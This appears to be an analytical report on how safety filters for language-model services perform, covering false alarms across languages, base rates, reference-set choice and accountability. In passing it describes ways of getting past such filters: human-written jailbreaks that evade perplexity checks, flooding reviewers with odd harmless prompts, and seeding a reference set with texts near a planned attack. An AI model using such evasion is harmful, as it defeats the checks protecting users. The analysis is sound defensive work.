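*HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026), a report on a pair of open harm classifiers from the company Astroware AI, describes an early version whose developers had translated only the harmful half of the training data. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. A version trained only on English instead missed many more harmful prompts after translation.

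The developers fixed this by training on harmful and harmless prompts in all 46 languages. This resembles Feng and colleagues' remedy of adding harmless Swahili texts, but it took far more work. The final training set has about 1.2 million prompts, and training the smaller model took eight hours on two high-end graphics processors. Adding 20 texts to a reference set and recomputing a mean and covariance matrix is trivial by comparison, which is an advantage of typicality filters.

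Adding languages can also make a classifier less accurate in its original language. *HALOGUARD 1.0* reports that when the amount of translated material wasn't limited, harmless translations came to dominate the data and the classifier missed more harmful English prompts. The developers had to limit how much each language contributed. The smaller model's published false alarm rate of 4.3 per cent is an average over seven benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether false alarms are equally common in all 46 languages.

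Translation problems also matter for reference sets. When one model refused to translate a prompt, the translation pipeline stored its Swahili refusal as a harmless user message. More than a quarter of another model's Yoruba output contained pointless repetition. An automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found to be accurate. Language models also tended to turn slang into formal prose. A filter with a reference set full of such translations would treat repetition as normal in Yoruba and slang as unusual in Swahili.

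In *AFRIGUARD* (2026), Azime, Alabi and colleagues tested harm classifiers on ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu. They had a language model write two safe and two unsafe prompts for each of a set of scenarios, which were set in particular countries. Native speakers labelled the prompts and corrected the machine translations. Because the safe and unsafe prompts share a language and a setting, a classifier has to recognise the intent to tell them apart.

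Nearly half of the specialised classifiers had an F1 score of 53.1 per cent or less, where guessing would give about 50. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to pass harmful prompts, while the others tended to flag harmless ones. A user who writes in Hausa could therefore have ordinary questions blocked or get little protection, depending on which product the operator chose.

General-purpose language models did better. One that its developers had adapted to African languages reached an average F1 of 90.6 per cent. Azime and colleagues also trained a 270-million-parameter classifier on their own data, and it performed competitively with much larger ones. Trained classifiers evidently need not perform poorly in these languages, so a fair comparison with typicality filters should include classifiers trained on them.

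### What T3's language results leave out

T3's AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in 14 languages does not measure how often it flags harmless requests in those languages. Ganguly and colleagues compared the toxic prompts in each language with safe text from OpenAssistant, not with harmless prompts in the same language. If the safe text is English, a filter that flagged all Hindi text and no English text would get a perfect score on the Hindi test.

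OpenAssistant, as first released in 2023, has messages in 35 languages. A little under half are in English and about a quarter are in Spanish. Korean, Polish and Turkish account for 1 per cent or less each, and none are in Hindi. Ganguly and colleagues describe their filter as trained only on English, so they presumably used only the English messages. If they didn't, the filter was also trained on some harmless Korean and Polish but no Hindi, and the 14 results don't all show how it treats languages that weren't in its training data.

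The high scores may still partly reflect real recognition of harm. MOOD's 98.4 per cent needn't apply to T3, because T3 uses general text encoders, not the activations of a classifier trained on English conversations. One of its three encoders, BGE-M3, seems to place texts with similar meanings together across languages. *HALOGUARD 1.0* used BGE-M3 to find refusals among its translations, by comparing each translation with 16 standard refusal phrases, only some of them in English. Refusals in other languages had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 to the closest phrase, while genuine translations scored 0.40 to 0.61.

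If BGE-M3 treats other messages as it treats refusals, it could place a harmless question in Hindi near similar questions in English. But refusals are an easy case because they are short and formulaic. T3 also combines BGE-M3's measures with those of two other encoders, one of which, E5-Large-v2, is a model for English. A Hindi question that is normal by BGE-M3's measures could still get a high score because it is unusual by E5's.

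The published AUROC values are compatible with T3 flagging either 2 per cent of harmless Hindi prompts or nearly all of them.

### A test that could settle it

Most of the material for a better test already exists. *AFRIGUARD* has about 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages, roughly half of them safe, along with English versions. A tester could give T3 an English reference set, choose the threshold that flags 1 per cent of the safe English prompts, and count how many of the same prompts it flags in Hausa or Amharic. Since the content would be the same, any increase would come from the language or the translation.

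The tester could then add 20, 100 and 400 safe prompts in each language from *AFRIGUARD*'s separate training portion, and count the false alarms again each time. At each step, the tester should also report how many *unsafe* prompts in that language the filter catches, which MOOD's Swahili test couldn't measure. If false alarms fell to 1 per cent and the filter still caught as many unsafe prompts, Feng and colleagues would be right that the problem is easy to fix. About 500 safe prompts per language would easily be enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent from 7.6 per cent, but not from 1.5 per cent.

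Translated prompts can't represent everyone, so the tester would also need messages people wrote themselves. The tweets show why dialects should be counted separately. Second-language writing should be too, though it's unclear whether a filter would flag it more or less often than native speakers' writing. Learners' mistakes could trigger a perplexity filter, as the earlier example of a typing error suggests, but learners may also prefer common words and simple sentences, which lower perplexity. A tester could ask native speakers, dialect speakers and learners to make the same harmless requests in their own words, then compare how often the filter flags each group.

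## How often new and unusual requests are flagged

Requests in fluent English can also lie far from a reference set. A chemist may ask about a compound that nobody had made when the developer collected the set, or a novelist may ask for a chapter without verbs. Harmless requests like these are rare, but harmful requests may be even rarer, in which case most flags are false alarms.

### When harm is rare

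*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a medical test to explain the problem. The test is right 99 per cent of the time, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who are ill but also gives a positive result for 9,999 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having the disease. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare the disease is.

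For a filter, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful requests that it flags, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Its filter performs like the best monitor that Feng and colleagues built on Gemma 2 9B, which caught 45.7 per cent of harmful conversations on average and flagged 1 per cent of familiar harmless ones. The filter would flag 457 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 4 per cent of its flags would be correct.

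The share of one in 1,000 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Harmful share of requests | Correct flags per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45,700 | 9,000 | 84 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 4,570 | 9,900 | 32 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 457 | 9,990 | 4.4 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46 | 9,999 | 0.5 per cent |

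Catching more harmful requests would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, only about 9 per cent of flags would be correct even if the filter caught every harmful request. If the filter caught 44.8 per cent of them, cutting the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.05 per cent would raise the share of correct flags from about 4 per cent to nearly half, but a stricter threshold also catches fewer harmful requests. When Feng and colleagues halved the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, detection fell from 44.8 to 35.5 per cent in that set of results. With one request in 1,000 harmful, that change would raise the share of correct flags only from about 4 to 7 per cent.

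Axelsson reached the same conclusion about intrusion detection. In his example, a small computer network produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches 70 per cent of intrusions needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for 58 per cent of its alarms to be correct. The anomaly detectors with published results had false alarm rates at least ten times as high.

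Harm classifiers have this problem too. Without the distance scores, the classifier in the example would raise 388 correct flags and the same 9,990 false alarms. Typicality filters differ from harm classifiers in which harmless requests they flag, and in how quickly false alarms increase when people find new uses for a service.

### Harmless text that looks strange

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 harmless prompts and 1,407 prompts that used machine-generated gibberish to attack a chatbot. Nearly 90 per cent of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as attacks. High scores occurred in prompts with code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages, particularly when the prompt was very short.

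Technical text often scores high because a language model can't predict a variable name a programmer has just invented, the random characters at the end of a web address, or the result of a measurement. Shi and colleagues therefore doubt that one threshold can suit every topic.

Short prompts score high on perplexity because the model has little context for its predictions. Suppose the first token it scores has a probability of one in 10,000, and every later token has a probability of one in ten. A two-token prompt then has a perplexity of 316, while a 50-token prompt has one of about 11. For some one-word messages, including "yes", "thanks" and "continue", the calculation gave no number.

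Such messages make sense only as part of a conversation, so it helps to score them in context. The intrusion detector in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* computes the probability of each log entry given earlier ones. A chat filter could do the same with messages, and "yes" would look ordinary after a question. Scoring in context wouldn't help someone who opens a conversation with an unfamiliar problem.

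Alon and Kamfonas concluded that a perplexity threshold alone would risk too many false alarms. They judged filters by the F2 score,

$$F_2=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number of misses and $FP$ the number of false alarms. A miss therefore counts as much as four false alarms. On the test prompts, a threshold of 400 scored 83.3 per cent and a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2 per cent. The sentence "This film is goodd", from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, would fail even the higher threshold because of its typing error.

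They then added the prompt's length as a second feature. The attacks were long, because the gibberish followed a complete request, while many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short. A classifier trained on both features scored 94.2 per cent. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, because they read like normal text.

Alon and Kamfonas don't give false alarm rates, but their scores allow an estimate. If all 23 human-written jailbreaks scored below both thresholds, the threshold of 400 flagged about 1 per cent of the roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts, and the threshold of 1,000 flagged 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The classifier with both features apparently flagged only one harmless prompt. Even a rate of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent would mean 1,000 to 3,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

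One false alarm is an excellent result, but the classifier was trained on labelled attacks, so it is no longer a typicality filter. Its harmless test prompts also came from the same collections as its training prompts. A pasted crash report or several pages of experimental verse could be long and hard to predict, like the attacks.

An embedding-based filter should react less to a typing error or an invented variable name, because the embedding summarises the whole text. It may react more to a subject missing from the reference set.

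### When people find new uses

The 1 per cent false alarm rate holds only for harmless text similar to what the developer used to set the threshold. People's use of a service changes after the threshold is set. A reference set collected in 2019 would have contained no questions about COVID-19, but millions of people were asking them a few months later. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when an operator gives a chatbot a new tool or a software company releases a new programming framework.

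Let $\alpha$ be the false alarm rate on familiar requests, $\beta$ the rate on unfamiliar ones, and $u$ the share of harmless requests that are unfamiliar. The overall false alarm rate is

$$f=(1-u)\,\alpha+u\,\beta.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 per cent, $\beta$ is 50 per cent and just 2 per cent of harmless requests are unfamiliar, the overall false-alarm rate is 1.98 per cent. In the million-request example, false alarms would rise from 9,990 to about 19,800, and only about two flags in 100 would be correct. This value of $\beta$ is hypothetical, but the same monitor had a much higher one on harmless Swahili.

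A test can easily overlook false alarms on new but harmless activity. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection fell sharply on new kinds of attack but false alarms did not rise correspondingly. He suspected that this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, so no detector faced a situation that was "novel, but benign".

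Tests of typicality filters have a similar gap. In MOOD, the only unfamiliar harmless conversations are the Swahili translations. Feng and colleagues, Alon and Kamfonas, and Ganguly and colleagues did not test a filter on a set of new research questions or experimental writing. The closest evidence comes from *SCOPE*, where the Mahalanobis gate rejected every reworded banking request. This suggests $\beta$ could be high for people who express themselves unusually, but it is unknown for new research or fiction.

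### Why the same people are flagged again and again

A filter with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent will flag some users more often than others, because the score depends on subject and style, which usually stay much the same from one of a user's requests to the next. If flags fell at random, someone who sent 100 requests would get one false alarm on average. A mathematician who works in an obscure field will send many obscure questions, and so may get many more.

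Suppose that 1,000 harmless users send 100 requests each, and the filter flags half of the requests from 20 of these users and none from the other 980. It raises 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 requests. The overall rate is 1 per cent, but those 20 users get about 50 false alarms each.

Rules that count flags make this worse. If the operator suspends any account with ten flags in 100 requests, false alarms that occur at random in 1 per cent of requests would almost never cause a suspension. With the uneven distribution, the operator would suspend nearly all of the 20 users and might take their repeated flags as proof of bad intent.

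Users who make new kinds of requests can't easily avoid false alarms. Resending the same text produces the same score, and rewording it doesn't make the subject less unusual. Adding their requests to the reference data should help later users with similar ones, but the first people to make a new kind of request will still get false alarms.

### Reading the answer as well as the request

Safety filters can reduce false alarms by looking at how the model responds. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks "How can I kill a child". This could be a threat or a programmer's question about ending a "child process", a program that another program has started. If the answer is full of operating-system commands, the user clearly meant the programming question.

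PROOD embeds the request and the response and joins the two embeddings into one list of numbers. A language model writes 200 example prompts that fit a label such as "harmful or illegal" and 200 that don't, and the developer fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group of prompts and their responses. The filter then compares the probability of a new pair under the two distributions, so it estimates a likelihood ratio and is not a pure typicality filter.

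On OR-Bench, the benchmark whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, PROOD had an average F1 of 0.927 across ten categories. COOD, an older method that Tint adapted to score prompts alone, had 0.891. The two methods also classify differently, so using the response may not account for the whole gain.

PROOD can check a response while the language model is still writing it, and it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the evidence is still not strong enough after 20 tokens, PROOD lets the text through. This avoids some false alarms, but a response that turns harmful later can get past it.

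*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) extends the idea with OutGuard, a harm classifier for models that process both images and text. OutGuard uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its response will be harmful. If the model is already about to refuse a dangerous request, OutGuard doesn't need to intervene.

OutGuard raised fewer false alarms than the other filters that Li and Zhan tested, but it still raised more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. With LLaVA, an open model, it wrongly blocked 7 per cent of safe cases in the familiar test and 21 per cent in the unfamiliar one. With Qwen, the figures were 6 and 26 per cent. XSTest includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and OutGuard led to refusals of 58 per cent of them with LLaVA and 63 per cent with Qwen. With the best other filter for each model, the figures were 71 and 78 per cent.

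Reading the response helps a filter more when a request is ambiguous than when it is clear and new. A good answer to a question about an unfamiliar compound will also discuss that compound, so a distance score may flag both. A harm classifier that reads the answer is more likely to classify it correctly as harmless, though OutGuard's results show that trained classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar data.

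### Blocking or reviewing

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system handles flagged text. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) list four drawbacks of a filter: harmful text that gets through, less useful answers, harmless text that gets rejected, and delay. Human review also takes reviewers' time and reduces privacy, because a stranger reads someone's conversation.

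Some products block unusual requests outright. The documentation for WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* shows how to restrict a service to programming by listing four permitted phrases, such as "write code" and "debug this function". The filter blocks any prompt whose similarity to these phrases is below 0.60. An error message pasted without explanation might well fall below that threshold.

With one request in 1,000 harmful, the example filter raises about 22 false alarms for every correct flag. Blocking is worthwhile only if the good of stopping one harmful request outweighs the harm of wrongly refusing 22 harmless ones. A request for help with a biological weapon easily meets this condition, but a request for a rude joke does not. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the filter wrongly refuses about 219 requests for every one it correctly blocks. The calculation treats all refusals as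 equally bad, although the fiftieth refusal in a month may drive a researcher away from the service.

Having a person review every flag avoids most wrong refusals but takes a lot of work. If the million requests arrive in one day and each of the 10,447 flags takes a minute to check, review takes 174 hours, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts. On average, they would find one harmful request for every 23 minutes of work. If the user already has the answer, the review comes too late to prevent that harm, though it can still reveal a repeat offender. Holding each flagged answer until someone checks it makes 9,990 harmless users wait.

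Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm before half of its warnings are false. Here, 96 per cent would be false. He also mentions old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Someone could similarly flood a review team with strange but harmless prompts before sending a harmful one.

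A second automatic check can reduce the review work. It has to read only about 1 per cent of requests, so the operator can use a slow and thorough model. If this check had the same error rates as OutGuard had on unfamiliar data with Qwen (2.6 per cent of harmful cases missed and 25.6 per cent of safe ones wrongly blocked), about 445 correct flags and 2,560 false alarms would remain. Then 15 flags in 100 would be correct, and review would take 50 hours instead of 174. The real gain could be smaller, because the two models may misclassify the same requests.

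A system can also choose its response based on what seems to be wrong. PROOD can use several labels at once, so a system could return an error message for meaningless text and send a suspected attack to the security team. A score based only on distance doesn't show what is wrong. If a request is only unfamiliar, logging it or asking the user what they mean does far less harm than refusing it.

### What an operator would have to measure

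An operator first needs to estimate what share of its own traffic is harmful, by having people read and label a random sample. If 10 requests in a sample of 10,000 are harmful, the true share is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 in 1,000. Flagged requests alone aren't enough for this estimate, because they leave out the harmful requests that the filter missed. In the example, a reviewer would have to read about 1,800 unflagged requests to find one that was harmful.

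To measure how the filter treats new work, the operator could freeze the reference set and threshold, then score harmless requests from each later month. A rising false alarm rate would show that usage was moving away from the reference set. The operator should count false alarms separately for each subject, tool and prompt length. Researchers and writers could also volunteer requests from their current work, which would fill the gap in the published tests.

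The operator should also record how many false alarms each user gets, whether the user then rewords the request, appeals or leaves the service, and how long a correction takes. Users who have left don't appear in later samples, so the measured false alarm rate can fall even if the filter hasn't improved.

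## Who chooses the reference set

A request is unusual only compared with some reference set, so whoever picks the texts in that set also decides whose requests the filter will stop. If a developer leaves questions about illegal drugs out of the set, people who ask them will probably get more false alarms, even though nobody wrote a rule about drugs.

Ganguly and colleagues changed T3's reference set between tests, which changed what T3 treated as safe. They used a general mixture for most tests, but for OR-Bench the reference set was harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They don't report how many of those prompts T3 would have flagged with the general mixture. Two operators running the same code with different reference sets could therefore treat a question about killing a computer process quite differently.

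### Who wrote T3's texts

In their main text, Ganguly and colleagues name three sources for the general mixture: Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by having a language model generate instructions. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly. Volunteers wrote about 95 per cent of the first release of OpenAssistant, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes who they were.

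More than 13,500 volunteers took part. English and Spanish dominate the collection because the project began among English-speaking open-source programmers, and well-known figures in Spanish machine learning then publicised it. The organisers announced a survey on the project's Discord chat server, and 270 people answered, about 2 per cent of the volunteers. Of these, 89.1 per cent identified as male, and the median age was 26. Active members were more likely to answer, so these figures are only a rough guide to the whole group. But a small number of very active people wrote much of the text, and Kilcher and colleagues accept that the collection probably over-represents the values and interests of those contributors.

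The messages still cover a broad range of subjects. An automatic analysis sorted the English ones into 33 topics, from cooking and music to quantum physics. Model-written collections may be narrower. Kilcher and colleagues criticise Alpaca and similar sets for relying on a fixed list of instruction types, which limits their complexity and creativity.

OpenAssistant's organisers also told contributors not to leave typing or grammatical errors in prompts and not to write prompts without a clear request. They banned text that would break the law of Germany, the UK, the USA or the contributor's own country. A developer who uses the collection as a reference set adopts these rules as part of the definition of ordinary text. People who write in a hurry or in a second language often break the rule against errors. How much this matters depends on the embedding models, which may react very little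 to spelling.

Contributors to the collection rated messages on a scale from "ordinary" to "creative", partly by how unlikely anyone was to ask such a question. A tester could hold some rated prompts back from the reference set and check whether T3 flags the creative ones more often.

### Three sources or four

Ganguly and colleagues describe the general mixture as free of toxic text. However, their appendix adds a fourth source, hh-rlhf, and they say its preferred responses include lists of profanities. Their settings for both the toxicity and jailbreak tests list all four sources in equal parts, but later in the appendix they again describe the mixture as three sources.

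The version with four fits the sample sizes better. For the jailbreak tests, Ganguly and colleagues used 40,000 texts as the reference set and held out another 15,000 as safe test prompts, 55,000 in total. Three equal shares would require about 18,300 texts from Dolly, which has only about 15,000. Four equal shares would require 13,750. This assumes that they divided the held-out texts equally too, and the code they released should show which version is correct.

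The extra source could have distorted the results by adding misses or false alarms. If the reference set contained toxic texts, T3 would accept similar ones, which adds misses. Any toxic text among the held-out "safe" prompts would count as a false alarm when T3 rightly flagged it, making T3 look worse than it is. The amount of toxic text is uncertain, because the appendix describes all the samples as prompts, while the warning about profanity concerns responses.

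Even one harmful text in the reference set can have a large effect. In the earlier toy example, the reference texts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, $k$ is 1, and a text at 9 lies outside every reference ball. Suppose a harmful text at 10 gets into the set. Its nearest neighbour is at 3, so its ball has a radius of 7 and covers everything from 3 to 17. The text at 9 now has a precision of 1 and a density of 0.2, which is the average density for ordinary text when there are five reference texts. An isolated text has a large ball because its neighbours are far away, so it can make a wide region look acceptable on these two measures.

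Reading a random sample is a poor way to find such texts. If 20 of the 40,000 are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of missing them all. An auditor could instead run a harm classifier over the whole set and read whatever it flags. At the speed Ganguly and colleagues measured for DuoGuard, classifying the whole set would take little more than a minute.

The classifier would miss some texts too. When Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on OpenAssistant, even the messages that moderators had deleted received low scores. The average obscenity score was 2.0 per cent for deleted messages and 0.6 per cent for those that stayed. They concluded that such scores aren't enough on their own to identify unsuitable messages.

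An auditor also needs the exact files, because descriptions of a collection can be wrong. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists German as the second most common language in OpenAssistant, at 20 per cent, and Spanish as the third, at 10 per cent, but Spanish is second in the collection itself. Ganguly and colleagues cite the paper on OpenAssistant's first release, but their appendix lists oasst2, a later release. With the files, an auditor could remove one source at a time, refit T3, and list the prompts whose verdicts change. The auditor would learn much more about the policy this way than from the names of the sources.

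### Whose writing earlier filters rejected

The best-documented precedent comes from the filters that developers apply to web pages before training a language model. These filters score text for quality or search it for forbidden words, and don't treat distance from a reference set as a sign of harm. But their developers also had to choose a standard for acceptable text, and researchers have examined whose writing met it.

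For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web, then used it to select pages that resembled the chosen sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

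Each of these factors has a modest effect, but the effects add up. Compare two schools:

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 2,000 | 500 |
| County | Entirely urban | Entirely rural |
| Adults with a degree | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Median home value | $800,000 | $200,000 |

School A's articles would score about 12 percentage points higher on average, based on the published coefficients. The factors explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, so they do not reliably predict the scores of any particular newspaper.

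Subject and style also affected the scores. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, so a high score was not a sign of accuracy. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

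These numbers don't apply to a typicality filter, because OpenAI's classifier learned from examples of both kinds of text. But a typicality filter has the same problem of choosing a standard. A reference set of news and encyclopedia articles could make a teenager's chatty message look unusual, even if nobody intended it.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents used to train several language models. C4's makers had removed every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words. This disproportionately removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

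The word list was also biased against long documents. According to the published totals, it removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8 per cent, but those documents contained 21 per cent of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the documents that remained. This is probably because long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, even when they aren't obscene.

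The finished collection was also geographically narrow. In a sample of its pages, 51.3 per cent were on servers in the United States. Nigeria had only 0.03 per cent as many, although tens of millions of Nigerians speak English. Dodge and colleagues warn that a server's location is an imperfect guide to where an author lives, but a gap this large is hard to explain by server location alone.

### Four ways to choose

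Ganguly and colleagues leave the choice to the developer. T3 needs so few reference texts that the developer can read them all. The developer can correct a mistake by adding or removing texts and refitting the filter. Operators and users can only ask the developer for these changes, unless the product lets them edit the set.

The operator of a service with a narrow purpose is better placed to choose the reference set because it knows what it wants to offer. Domain certification and WSO2's list of permitted phrases both rely on this knowledge. If the operator finds its definition too narrow, it can add examples the same day. A customer can go to a competitor if the filter wrongly blocks them, but someone who needs a tax office's or hospital's assistant usually can't.

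Past traffic is another possible source, and intrusion detectors commonly use it. It is easy to collect and contains the slang, spelling mistakes and odd subjects found in real users' messages. However, Deepak P and Abraham point out that what counts as mainstream in a dataset tends to follow the identities of the majority. Any unnoticed attack in the traffic also becomes part of what the filter treats as normal.

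Updating the reference set from past traffic can make the bias worse. Suppose 2 per cent of harmless messages are in a minority dialect, and the filter blocks half of these and 1 per cent of the others. If the operator rebuilds the set from the messages that got through, the dialect's share falls to about 1 per cent, and its messages may then look even more unusual. Only the operator has the logs, so only the operator can correct this, by reviewing blocked messages and adding the harmless ones to the set.

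The people most likely to be flagged could also supply texts. They know what their community normally asks, and would notice a stilted translation. Kilcher and colleagues give a broader reason for open collection: without it, a few laboratories control the good data and research becomes less inclusive. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes crowdsourcing as a way to democratise data for training models to be helpful and harmless. It argues that some uses of synthetic data and model judges instead move decisions from contributors to "more centralized authorities".

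An open invitation doesn't reach everyone, as the effect of publicity on OpenAssistant's languages shows. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that some dataset developers deliberately recruit people from under-represented groups. Contributors also need a way to correct the filter, not just the collection. OpenAssistant's volunteers could report a bad message, and a moderator could delete it, but a filter that had already used the message would keep it until its developer downloaded a newer version of the collection.

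For a general assistant, a combination seems better than any one of these. The developer could curate a base set, communities could add what it lacks, and the operator could use past traffic to find gaps, but not to decide what is acceptable.

### Adding harmless texts after checking them

To reduce false alarms, Feng and colleagues propose adding harmless texts to the reference data after checking them. This worked well with 20 Swahili conversations, but their test left out the checking. The conversations were machine translations of ones they already knew to be safe, so nobody had to read Swahili to approve them.

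A reviewer has to understand a language well enough to tell a threat from a joke. Machine translation helps with plain requests, but it can lose the slang or allusion that makes a message threatening or harmless. An operator may have no reviewer for a language with few users, in which case the false alarms will continue, even if they are easy to fix in principle.

Somebody also has to notice that the filter is flagging harmless text. If a system sends flagged messages to reviewers, they will see the same kinds of harmless messages repeatedly. If it blocks messages automatically, the only person who sees the error may be a user who doesn't know why the system refused. An operator could have people check a random sample of blocked messages in each language instead of waiting for complaints.

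The ease of the remedy is also a security risk, because a filter that accepts a whole language after 20 examples might also accept a kind of attack after 20. In the earlier example of a million requests, the monitor flagged 457 harmful ones. If reviewers mistakenly approved 2 per cent of these, they would add about nine harmful texts to the reference set. An attacker could also send harmless texts that lie close to a planned attack, and reviewers could approve these without making a mistake.

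Several precautions would make this harder:

- The developer can limit how many additions come from one account and require a second reviewer for sensitive subjects.
- Before each update, the developer can test the new filter on a fixed collection of harmful texts in the same language, and reject the update if misses rise.
- Each added text can carry a record of who approved it and when, so that the developer can remove a bad batch later.

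### What accountability would require

Gururangan and colleagues ask developers to document how and why they selected their texts, even if the reason is just that a source was available. Dodge and colleagues want documentation of where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. For a typicality filter, the documentation would include the version of each collection, the number of texts in each language, and the rule for selecting them. The operator should also record later additions and deletions.

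If an operator publishes the reference texts, outsiders can audit them, but attackers can use them to write prompts that resemble ordinary ones, and any past conversations among them may contain private information. An operator with good reason to keep the texts secret could let an independent auditor read them and publish only the set's composition.

The reference set's composition doesn't show how the filter treats people, so the operator also needs to report error rates for each group. Deepak P and Abraham propose comparing a group's share of all flagged cases with its share of the data. They argue that people don't choose their sex or ethnicity, so no group should bear more than its share of the inconvenience of being flagged. This comparison is easy to make because nobody has to judge which flags are correct, but it can miss differences in false alarms. Suppose two groups of equal size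 each receive 100 flags, of which 50 are correct in one group and 5 in the other. Their shares are equal, but the second group has nearly twice as many false alarms. To find this out, the operator needs people to label messages from both groups.

Individual users need a way to appeal. The notice they receive should explain that the filter flagged their message as unusual, without implying that anyone found it harmful. Someone who reads the language of the message should then review it while an answer would still be useful. If the appeal succeeds, the developer should consider adding similar texts to the reference set, after the usual checks, so that the next person with the same question doesn't have to appeal too. Community groups should also be able to appeal on behalf of many users, because one person can't see a pattern across accounts.

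European law already requires some disclosure in related areas. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must report on the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language, and users can challenge decisions through a complaints process that can't be fully automated. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Neither law specifically requires a developer to disclose the reference set of a safety filter. Swahili is not an official EU language, so a platform could meet the reporting rule without publishing anything about false alarms in Swahili.
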